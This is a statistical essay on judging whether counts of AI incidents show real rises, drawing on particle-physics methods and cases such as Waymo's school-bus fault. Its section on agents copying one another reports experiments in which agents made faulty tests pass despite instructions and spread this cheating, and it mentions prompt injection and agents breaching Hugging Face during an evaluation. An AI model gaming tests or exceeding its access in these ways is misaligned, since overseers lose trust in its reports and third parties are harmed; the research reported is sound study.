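A p-value also does not measure how well the alternative fits. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives an example in which background predicts 1 event, a new theory predicts 10, and the experiment records 10. This is a five-sigma result, and the count is over a million times as probable under the new theory. With ten times as much data, the predictions become 10 and 100. If the experiment now records 31, the result is again about five sigma, but the count is about a hundred million times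 as probable under background as under the new theory, and neither explanation fits well. Similarly, if a suspected failure mode should have raised an incident count tenfold but the count only triples, neither background nor the failure mode fits well, and a third explanation, such as growing use, may fit better.

### Looking in many places

Physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass look for an excess anywhere in a wide range of masses, and a wider range makes a chance excess more likely. They therefore report two p-values. The local p-value is the probability of an excess at least as significant arising by chance at the mass where it was seen, and the global p-value is the probability of one arising by chance anywhere in the range. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

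Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found an approximation for it:

trials factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

where Z is the local significance and N is the effective number of independent regions in the range. They estimated N from 100 simulated experiments and confirmed the results with about a million more. In their example N was 5.6, which makes the trials factor 22 for a three-sigma excess and 36 for a five-sigma one. It exceeds the number of regions because the search can also shift its position within each region to make the most of a fluctuation.

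Incident categories are separate boxes, so the calculation is simpler. If a team makes N independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value of p or less is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to N × p when that product is small. Suppose the team tests 24 risk categories every month for a year and raises the alarm at p = 0.0024, the value for eight data losses. That makes 288 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 50%. (It is lower in practice because the exact test is cautious. If every category averages two incidents a month, it is about 31%.) To keep the chance below 5% for the year, the team can divide 0.05 by 288, which gives a threshold of 0.00017, or 3.6 sigma. A month would then need ten data losses to raise the alarm, rather than eight. This division, known as the Bonferroni correction, is valid even if the tests are related.

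*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a more lenient approach for screening, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false results among those flagged within a chosen limit. The analyst ranks the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/N times the limit, and flags the k smallest. With 24 categories and a limit of 10%, a category flagged on its own needs a p-value below 0.0042, so the eight data losses would qualify. In a year when nothing changed, the team would follow up about one false lead.

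The extent of the search depends partly on who is assessing the result. Grosso and colleagues note that a three-sigma excess that excites a graduate student may be unremarkable to the head of the experiment, who oversees hundreds of analyses. Similarly, the same eight incidents are weaker evidence for a regulator watching fifty products than for a company testing one. Anyone who quotes a global p-value should therefore say which search it covers.

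The correction fails when the analyst defines the category after reading the incidents, as could happen with the deleted backups, because nobody can list every other pattern that would have seemed striking. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) makes this criticism of a claimed particle with a mass of 151 GeV, about 160 times that of a proton. The original analysis used a trials factor of 5, but the comment calculates a factor of about 12 for the mass range alone. It calls the rest of the effect "imponderable" because it was unknown which tests and datasets the original team would have chosen if the data had been different.

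Grosso and colleagues recommend following up an unexpected anomaly with a targeted search on independent data. An organisation could write down a definition of the backup failure, check last year's records against it, and then count only incidents from later months. If there were none last year and three occur next month, the p-value is 0.0005, with no hidden trials factor.

### Where five sigma came from

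Physicists adopted a high threshold because too many of their claimed discoveries did not hold up. In 1968, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that graphs in his field contained at least 100,000 new potential bumps a year. As Grosso and colleagues recount, chance alone would make several of these four-sigma effects and hundreds of them three-sigma effects. A five-sigma fluctuation would occur about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma and experimenters to treat anything less as a reason to repeat the experiment.

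Physicists of the period also had a program called GAME, which hid a real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed his own. A monitoring team could easily do the same with its incident charts.

Five sigma was thus a rough allowance for a trials factor that nobody could calculate at the time. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that many physicists now apply the rule without knowing this. Lyons argues against using five sigma for every claim and suggests thresholds that depend on how surprising the claim is, how many places physicists searched and how uncertain the measurement is. These range from three sigma for a process that established theory predicts to more than eight for a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light.

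### Two bumps in the data

The Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, run by separate teams. In 2011, the search for the Higgs boson turned up an excess at 126 GeV in ATLAS data. Its local significance was 2.9 sigma, close to the 2.8 sigma of the eight data losses. According to *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012), background had about a 15% chance of producing an excess at least this significant somewhere between 110 and 600 GeV, so the global significance was only about one sigma. *The Higgs Boson in the Standard Model* (2012) reports that CMS had an excess at 124 GeV with a local significance of 3.1 sigma.

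Data from 2012 settled whether the excess was real. *Observation of a new particle* (2012), the ATLAS discovery paper, gives a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global one of 5.1, which implies a trials factor of about 100. The excess appeared in several types of decay, including decays to two photons (4.5 sigma) and to four electrons or muons (3.6 sigma). The team also tested its background estimates where it expected almost no signal. In one check, it predicted 216 events, give or take about 43, and saw 182.

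In 2015, the ATLAS and CMS detectors both recorded an excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) reports that the ATLAS excess had a local significance of 3.9 sigma and a global significance of 2.1 sigma. To calculate the global figure, the ATLAS team simulated many experiments with only background, searched each over the same range of masses and widths, and recorded the most significant excess in each. The CMS excess reached 2.9 sigma locally but less than one sigma globally, according to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), one of the theory papers that tried to explain the excess as a new particle.

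The counts were small, with about seven background events expected around 750 GeV in one version of the ATLAS search. ATLAS fitted a smooth curve to the background and concluded that errors in the curve made little difference. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues disagreed in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2* (2016). They thought the curve followed the plentiful low-energy data and fitted poorly near the bump. With a more flexible curve, the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 standard deviations. The collider then delivered nearly four times as much data in 2016, and *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports no significant excess at that mass.

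Before more data arrived, the 750 GeV excess, which later vanished, was more significant both locally and globally than the excess that turned out to be the Higgs boson. In each case, a second detector had recorded a similar excess. Physicists had much better reason to expect a Higgs boson than a particle at 750 GeV, but it took more data to settle both cases.

### What could stand in for the mass peak

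Someone counting AI incidents rarely has these advantages. Physicists fix the region where they will look for a signal before they examine the data. The nearest equivalent is to write down a definition of the failure mode, and the products and dates to be covered, before reading the incident reports. The equivalent of a second detector would be a source that collects incidents by a different route, such as a company's own logs compared with user complaints. Two databases that both rely on newspapers share the same errors. Physicists can also get more data by running the accelerator longer, whereas more incidents usually mean more people harmed. It may be possible to get more data without further harm by rerunning the failed tasks in a sealed test environment.

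The mass peak is the feature of particle searches that is hardest to replace in incident data. A new particle adds events at one mass but not at neighbouring masses, so physicists can estimate the background from those neighbouring masses, measured at the same time with the same instrument. A new failure mode may also be concentrated in one model version, software tool or type of harm.

Suppose that a version released this month handles a quarter of all tasks but accounts for six of the eight data losses. If all versions were equally risky, each loss would have a one-in-four chance of involving the new one, and the probability of six or more would be 0.0042. This is the exact test again, with the new version as the on group, the other versions as the off group, and τ = 3. Increases in total use or press attention don't affect the result if they are by the same factor for all versions. The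 analyst needs only the new version's share of use, which the company that runs it should know.

The comparison can still mislead, because journalists may be more interested in a new version's accidents and its first users may give it harder tasks. The p-value for a cluster must also be corrected for the number of places where the analyst could have found one, which is called the trials factor. If a cluster in any of four versions, five tools or three types of harm would have been equally impressive, there were twelve such places, and the p-value rises from 0.0042 to about 0.05.

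### Whether a safety decision should wait for five sigma

The case for a high threshold is that AI incidents offer at least as many places to look for an excess as Rosenfeld's graphs did, and their background rate is far less certain. False alarms also take engineers away from fixing known problems. Rolling back an update in response to one may restore the failures the update had fixed, and people will eventually stop responding to a team that keeps raising false alarms. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives doubt about the background model as a reason for requiring five sigma, since a three-sigma effect may be nothing if the analyst has underestimated the errors severalfold.

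But physicists chose five sigma for situations where waiting does little harm and a false discovery can misdirect a whole field. They accept much weaker evidence where mistakes do less harm. To rule out a particle at a given mass, they use 95% confidence, or 1.6 sigma, because someone can always look again. With AI incidents, delay does harm. If data losses continued at eight a month, the organisation would typically need four months to reach five sigma. Waiting that long instead of acting after the first month would mean about 18 additional losses.

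An organisation can set its threshold for acting by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If acting without need does harm C, and failing to act on a real problem does harm L, acting is better when the probability of a real problem exceeds C/(C + L). Suppose that needlessly suspending the agents' permission to delete files would do as much harm as two data losses, and that waiting another month when the problem is real would allow six more losses. The organisation should act if the probability of a real problem is above 25%. After eight losses in a month, an analyst who began with a 1% chance of a real rise puts it at 60% and should act, while one who began with 0.1% puts it at 13% and should wait.

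Five sigma seems the wrong standard for most safety decisions. Reading the eight reports takes a few hours and needs hardly any statistical evidence to justify it. A temporary restriction may be worthwhile at two or three sigma, after allowing for the number of categories tested. A public claim that AI systems have begun to fail in a new way should meet a threshold closer to the physicists' five sigma, because other people will base policies on it and it is hard to retract.

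A higher threshold also protects poorly against a wrong background rate. Lyons points out that if systematic errors dominate and are twice as large as the analyst believed, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000. For such cases, he passes on Cousins's recommendation to work out how large the error would have to be to bring the result down to the threshold, and then ask whether an error that large is plausible. For the eight data losses, a doubling of either use or reporting would raise the p-value to 0.076, and such a doubling is entirely plausible for a fast-growing product in the news.

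## Experiments and case reports: when one cause produces many incidents

The p-values for the month with eight data losses assume that the losses were independent. Deployed AI systems can violate this assumption because they share models and updates. Prompt injection can also violate it, since an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and every agent that reads it may carry them out. When agents build on one another's work, one agent's mistake can spread to the next.

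### The dispersion factor

Suppose causes arrive as a Poisson process, on average ν a month, and each produces K incidents, where K varies from cause to cause. Statisticians call the total a compound Poisson count. To find its spread, sort the causes by size. By the thinning argument in the theory section, the causes that produce exactly k incidents are themselves a Poisson count, with some mean ν_k, independent of the causes of other sizes. Each of them adds k incidents, so together they add kν_k to the mean and k²ν_k to the variance. Adding up over all sizes, and writing E for an average, gives

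mean = νE[K], variance = νE[K²]

The dispersion factor φ is the variance divided by the mean:

φ = E[K²] / E[K]

If every cause produces one incident, φ is 1, as for any Poisson count. If every cause produces four, φ is 4. Causes that produce many incidents have the most effect on φ because K is squared. When 95% of causes produce one incident and 5% produce twenty, the average is about two incidents per cause, but φ is 10.7. If you pick an incident at random, φ is the expected number of incidents its cause produced.

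Z is roughly the excess divided by the standard deviation. Clustering multiplies the standard deviation by √φ, so Z shrinks by a factor of about √φ. With φ = 4, the exact Z of 2.8 for the eight data losses falls to 1.4. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, make the same correction to trends in self-driving records, with φ measured from the data.

An organisation could estimate φ from its baseline, but a year of monthly counts is too little data to do this reliably. Even if incidents were independent, twelve counts would often give an estimate anywhere from 0.35 to 2. A short baseline can also miss the causes that matter most. Suppose ordinary failures produce two separate losses a month, and about once in three years a bad update produces 18 in one month. The true φ is 4.4, but 72% of years contain no bad update. An analyst using one of those years as a baseline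 would probably estimate φ at about 1, and would put the chance of eight or more losses in a month at 0.0011 when it is about 0.028.

Under-reporting hides some of the clustering. If each incident has the same independent chance r of entering the records, the recorded counts have

φ_recorded = 1 + r(φ − 1)

With φ = 4 and one incident in five recorded, φ_recorded is 1.6. (Publicity can do the opposite.)

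### Incidents that trigger other incidents

The other form of dependence is contagion, in which an incident makes further incidents more likely. A standard model is the Hawkes process, often used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Original incidents arrive as a Poisson process. Each incident, original or not, directly triggers a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean m.

Let K now be the size of a whole cascade, including the incident that started it. Each incident that the first one triggers starts a cascade of its own, with the same average size. So

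E[K] = 1 + mE[K], which gives E[K] = 1/(1 − m)

The triggered cascades together form a compound Poisson count with an average of m causes, so their variance is mE[K²]. An average square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, and therefore

E[K²] = mE[K²] + 1/(1 − m)², which gives E[K²] = 1/(1 − m)³

Dividing by E[K] leaves

φ = 1/(1 − m)²

If each incident triggers an average of m = 0.5 others, cascades contain two incidents on average, φ is 4 and Z halves. At m = 0.8, φ is 25 and Z falls to a fifth of its original value. At m = 1 or more, cascades can grow without limit and there is no stable background rate to estimate.

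The formula applies when the counting period is much longer than a cascade. If cascades last several months, each monthly count includes only part of any one cascade. This makes φ smaller, but the counts in neighbouring months are no longer independent.

Contagion also raises the average number of incidents. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles it, even if original incidents are no more frequent. An organisation might raise m without noticing, by letting its agents share more of their work.

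### Agents that copy one another

This kind of contagion occurs among AI agents, at least in the laboratory. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

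Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of each member's code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty.

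To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

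These rates would inflate φ considerably. If one agent in a team of 16 cheats and 94% of the other 15 follow, there are about 15 cheats in total, including the original, so φ is about 15 and Z shrinks almost fourfold. If only one cheat in five entered the records, φ would still be about 3.8.

Real values of m could be much lower, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and a cheat becomes an incident only if the bad code does some harm. How far cheating spread also depended on the problem and the model. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Switching models could therefore change a company's incident rate and its φ at the same time.

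From a count of cheats alone, it is hard to tell whether agents copied one another or responded to a shared cause, although the remedies are different. In the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 in teams without the sentence and with an empty record.

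### Agents that fail together

Dependence also weakens the safeguards that keep errors from becoming incidents. Pan and colleagues, citing 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, report that agents built on the same model show strong co-failure, meaning they tend to fail on the same occasions. So an engineer can't multiply the agents' separate failure rates to find how often they all fail. Suppose one agent does a task, another checks it, and each errs 1% of the time. A mistake would get past both once in 10,000 tasks if they erred independently, but once in 200 if the checker missed half of the first agent's mistakes. Any change that makes the two agents more alike could therefore raise the incident count without making either less accurate.

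An older driving study shows how researchers can measure this kind of dependence. Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024) used a physics-based simulator to inject errors into three parts of a self-driving system: the modules that detect objects in two dimensions, detect them in three dimensions, and locate the car. They then fitted a model in which

error rate of a module = its own baseline rate + extra rate triggered by errors in the other modules

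This is a Hawkes process with several kinds of event, and it described the errors better than models that treated the modules as independent. The researchers knew which errors they had injected. For deployed AI agents, however, Rong Pan and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a long-running record of failures, usage and connections between agents from which to estimate the triggered part. Any value of m for these agents is therefore a guess.

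### Counting causes instead of incidents

If incidents cluster, an organisation could count causes instead of incidents. Suppose engineers read the eight reports and find that five of the losses came from one bug, while the other three were unrelated. That makes four causes this month. Against 24 independent causes in the baseline year, p rises from 0.0024 to 0.16, which is very weak evidence of an increase.

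This comparison is fair only if the engineers have examined the old incidents as closely as the new ones. The table shows how much the result depends on how the incidents are grouped.

| What the analyst counts | n_on | n_off | p | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, all assumed independent | 8 | 24 | 0.0024 | 2.8 |
| Causes; five of this month's losses share a bug | 4 | 24 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| The same, but baseline losses also came in pairs | 4 | 12 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
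| Causes; all losses came in batches of four | 2 | 6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

People usually investigate the incidents that raised the alarm but not last year's, so they will find more shared causes in the on period than in the off period. The test will then understate the rise.

The larger difficulty is that counting causes reduces the bug to a single event, however much damage it does, when it may be what the organisation was looking for. By the rule of Li and colleagues, the bug is a new failure mode if one specific check would have prevented all five losses and no existing safeguard would have. The p-value of 0.16 concerns whether faults are arriving more often. That is a sensible question about a team of engineers or a release process, but it has little to do with whether one of this month's faults is new.

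Whether to treat the five losses as noise depends on the baseline. If a bug that caused several losses appeared every few months last year, another one is part of the background, and the analyst should allow for it through φ. If last year's 24 losses had 24 separate causes, a bug that produces five is unlike anything in the baseline, and inflating φ to accommodate it would hide the signal.

A faulty update that wipes five customers' files overnight is one event with five victims. But a bug can stay in the product and delete files whenever a user happens to give a certain command. While the bug is present, one user's accident does not make another's more likely. The incidents are then close to a Poisson process with a higher rate, and the ordinary test on incidents is a valid way to detect it.

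Counting incidents is the right way to test whether more harm is occurring than before, while testing whether faults are becoming more frequent requires counting causes. Neither count identifies a new failure mode. Engineers who have read the cases closely enough to group them by cause already know about the bug and no longer need a p-value to detect it.

Grouping incidents by cause is uncertain when the only evidence is a news story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Two researchers independently assigned each incident a main failure mode. Their agreement on a sample of 150 was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. The categories were broad, such as malicious use. Deciding from press reports whether two accidents share a specific software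 fault would probably be harder, though a company with logs would find it easier.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The Austin school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who don't stop, and it mails them tickets.

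In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release dated August 20. Waymo described the resulting fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how it predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

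| Date | What happened | Violations recorded in Austin since August 19 |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First known incident from the fault | – |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation | – |
| October 29 | School district demands a fix | 12 |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs new software | – |
| November 20 | District asks Waymo to stop driving during bus hours | 19 |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
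| Mid-January 2026 | District repeats its request | 24 |

The running totals come from the district, as reported by NewsNation (*Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*), FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*) and School Transportation News.

At Waymo, a rising count helped engineers find the fault. According to the recall filing, they identified the behaviour in October while analysing "increased rates of events" in which cars passed buses with the stop arm extended. The increase led them to examine these events, which is how they found the cause.

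Outside the company, the failure came to light mainly through one video, which showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists media reports as the prompt. The video also led the Austin district to review its own footage. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing. The district had been ticketing the cars, but it was also ticketing thousands of other vehicles, for a total of more than 6,700 tickets since August, according to NewsNation. Chance alone would make a total that large vary by about 82, so Waymo's 19 violations would have been undetectable in it.

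A test on Waymo's violations alone might or might not have found the fault, depending on when the unrelated violations occurred. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Those 51 days can serve as the on period, and the preceding 37 days, back to the start of the school year, as the off period. If the cars met buses equally often throughout, the ratio of off-period to on-period exposure, τ, is 37/51, or 0.73. If all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations had some other explanation. If all seven came before September 25, the counts are 12 in the on period and 7 in the off period, and p is 0.42. If only one did, the counts are 18 and 1, and p is 0.0005. Even the smaller p-value overstates what the test could have shown at the time, because the dates come from Waymo's later diagnosis. Counting causes instead of violations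 would not have helped, since the fault would be one cause among as many as eight.

The Waymo cars all shared the fault, so ticketing one did not change the others. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

The violations after the fix are harder to interpret. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the district's lawyers complained that five had occurred after November 5, when Waymo had assured them that updates were in place. But all 19 violations before the letter had happened by November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the new software did not reach every car until November 17. The five may have involved cars that still had the fault.

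The later incidents can't be explained that way. From November 15 to January 14, the district's total rose by five, compared with about 13 expected at the earlier rate. Under the exact test, the probability of a fall this large by chance is 0.03, which suggests that the fix helped. If three of those weeks were school holidays, however, the probability is 0.19. The calculation should use the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus rather than the number of days.

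At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the report, on January 12 a Waymo stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. A check on the software's predictions would not have prevented this, so by Li and colleagues' rule it is a separate failure mode, even though a camera on the bus would record the same violation. Five other vehicles also passed that bus.

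The case was still open a year after it began. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and that NHTSA is keeping the total count confidential.

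Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the fix greatly reduced their rate. The fault was widespread for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If 60% of the incidents happened after the fix and the other 40% in the two months before it, the monthly rate fell by about three-quarters. That would still leave open whether the remaining incidents came from the old fault, from remote assistants or from something new. NHTSA had requested the information it would need to find out in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), when it asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, and for the software version and cause of every incident.

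## Public incident databases: why the background rate is unstable

One entry in the AI Incident Database covers at least 19 of the Waymo school-bus violations. The entry is dated December 4, 2025, although all 19 happened before Waymo finished installing its fix in November. A monthly chart of the database would therefore show them as one incident in December, after the fix.

Few governments require companies to report AI incidents, so claims that incidents are rising usually rest on public databases like this one. Anyone who applies the counting test to a database's totals must either know how much the background rate changed or assume that it stayed the same.

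### How news becomes a count

The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly stories they happened to read. Human editors then decide which stories describe separate incidents. The OECD runs a more automated monitor, in which language models sort clusters of articles from a news-tracking service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. In 2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 1,460.

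The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues encountered such duplicates when they searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a rise of about eight sigma. After they removed duplicates and general accounts of the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The exact test then gives p = 0.31.

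Most incidents never get as far as either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages, shown here for an agent that deletes a user's files:

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detection | The user notices that files are missing |
| Attribution | The user works out that the agent deleted them |
| Recording | Somebody keeps a log or writes an account |
| Disclosure | The account reaches someone who reports it |
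| Capture | A contributor or news service picks up the report |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition of an incident |

The reporting probability is the product of the six pass rates. If half of the incidents that reach each stage get through it, one incident in 64 enters the database. Raising every pass rate from 50% to 54% would increase the count by 59%, and probably nobody would notice a change that small at any one stage.

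Incidents are more likely to reach a public database when the harm is dramatic and the victims speak English and complain publicly. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. This bias would cancel out of the exposure ratio, τ, if it were constant, but the proportion of incidents that get recorded changes over time.

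### The annual totals

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites annual incident totals from Stanford University's AI Index: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If exposure and reporting were the same each year, τ would be 1, and the Li and Ma formula would give 4.3 sigma for the rise from 2023 to 2024 and 5.3 sigma for the rise from 2024 to 2025. The second result exceeds the 5 sigma threshold that particle physicists conventionally use to claim a discovery.

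This result rejects the hypothesis that the expected count was the same in both years. Hardly anyone believed that hypothesis, because it requires use and reporting to have stayed constant. The significance falls to 3.1 sigma if the product of exposure and reporting probability grew by 20% in 2025, and the excess disappears if that product grew by 55%.

AI use almost certainly grew by more than that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If exposure had only doubled between the two years, the expected count for 2025 would have been 466, which is more than the actual 362.

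Neither figure is a good measure of exposure for the whole database, which includes deepfake scams, robotaxi crashes and wrongful arrests. Company spending, for example, is a poor guide to how often fraudsters clone voices. So τ is very uncertain, and the ceiling from the theory section applies. If the estimate of τ is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the significance of a 55% rise cannot exceed 1.1 sigma, however many incidents there are.

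### Three batches of new entries

Use has less time to grow over shorter periods, but the incident count can still rise substantially from one to the next. The database's editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes a summary of new entries every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. The May edition listed 109 for the next three months, and the August edition listed 148 for May to July. Comparing the third batch with the first two (n_on = 148, n_off = 217, τ = 2) gives 2.9 sigma, slightly more than the eight data losses gave in the invented example.

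But Atherton warns against reading the batch this way, because its clusters partly reflect what he was researching. Reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards. The batch has 15 entries about Kosovo, six of them on events in 2025. Without those 15, the significance falls to 1.8 sigma. That comparison is a little unfair, since Atherton had also searched Balkan sources for the second batch, which has at least ten entries from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Removing these as well raises the significance to 2.2 sigma.

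The dates of the incidents are better evidence. In the first batch, 62 of the 108 entries describe events dated within the three months it covers. In the third, 41 of the first 122 entries do, so at most 67 of all 148 can. The number of current incidents therefore rose by at most five and may well have fallen. The growth came from older incidents that the editor added.

### Late entries

Sorting incidents by when they happened avoids that mistake, but the counts for past years then change as more incidents are added. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures for earlier years are still being updated. At least 37 of the entries added between May and July 2026 concern events in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the 362 incidents that the AI Index gave for that whole year.

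A fair comparison uses counts taken equally long after each year ended, such as the 2024 count as of early 2025 and the 2025 count as of early 2026. The AI Index totals for 2024 and 2025 roughly meet this condition, since each comes from the edition published the following year. The 2023 total of 149 comes from the same edition as the 2024 total of 233, so editors had an extra year to find 2023 incidents, and the rise from 2023 to 2024 is probably understated. Using the latest figures for both 2024 and 2025 would understate the rise between those years in the same way. Even with equal delays, the counts are comparable only if editors searched equally hard for incidents from each year.

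The delay before an incident is reported also differs between types of harm. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, the median since 2021 is one day, though some incidents from before 2019 were reported years later. A monthly total of all incidents will therefore be more complete for deepfakes than for cars.

### Media attention

News coverage can rise while harm falls. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues found that database entries about self-driving cars rose slightly, but not significantly, over the next six months. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, as California law required, and that number fell to almost none over the same period.

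The database also influences the news it collects. In February 2026, Atherton wrote in a blog roundup that fraud using deepfakes had become "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran an article on deepfake fraud at industrial scale and called the roundup a study. If such an article prompts other journalists to look for deepfake scams, their stories become new entries, and the next roundup has more of them to describe. This is the contagion described in the previous section, except that reports, rather than incidents, lead to more of the same. It raises φ as well as the average count.

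### Changes in how incidents are sorted

A test for one type of incident also depends on the rule that assigns incidents to types. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a language-model classifier that rates every entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm. Ten come from an earlier scheme. The developers added psychological harm, harm to public knowledge, and child sexual exploitation, and have repeatedly revised the classifier after spot-checks. They say it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advise treating trends in its output as only indicative.

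Small revisions to a classifier matter most when it has to find a few incidents among many irrelevant stories. Suppose that 10,000 clusters of news articles arrive each month and 100 of them describe real incidents. A classifier that finds all 100 and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest gives a count of 199. If an update raises that 1% to 1.5%, the monthly count rises by a quarter, to about 249, even if the real incidents and the news coverage stay the same. Running one version of the classifier over all the years removes this artificial jump but leaves the false incidents in the count.

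### Searches prompted by a disclosure

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) attributes the breach to insufficient safeguards on the evaluation. It also reports that AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

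In a hypothetical case, one company discloses a breach, and five others then search their logs for the past year and each find one of their own. If the analyst dates the breaches by when they became public, all six fall in the current month and none in the twelve months before, and the exact test gives a significance of more than five sigma. If the analyst instead uses the dates the breaches happened, one falls in the current month and five in the year before, and the p-value is 0.38.

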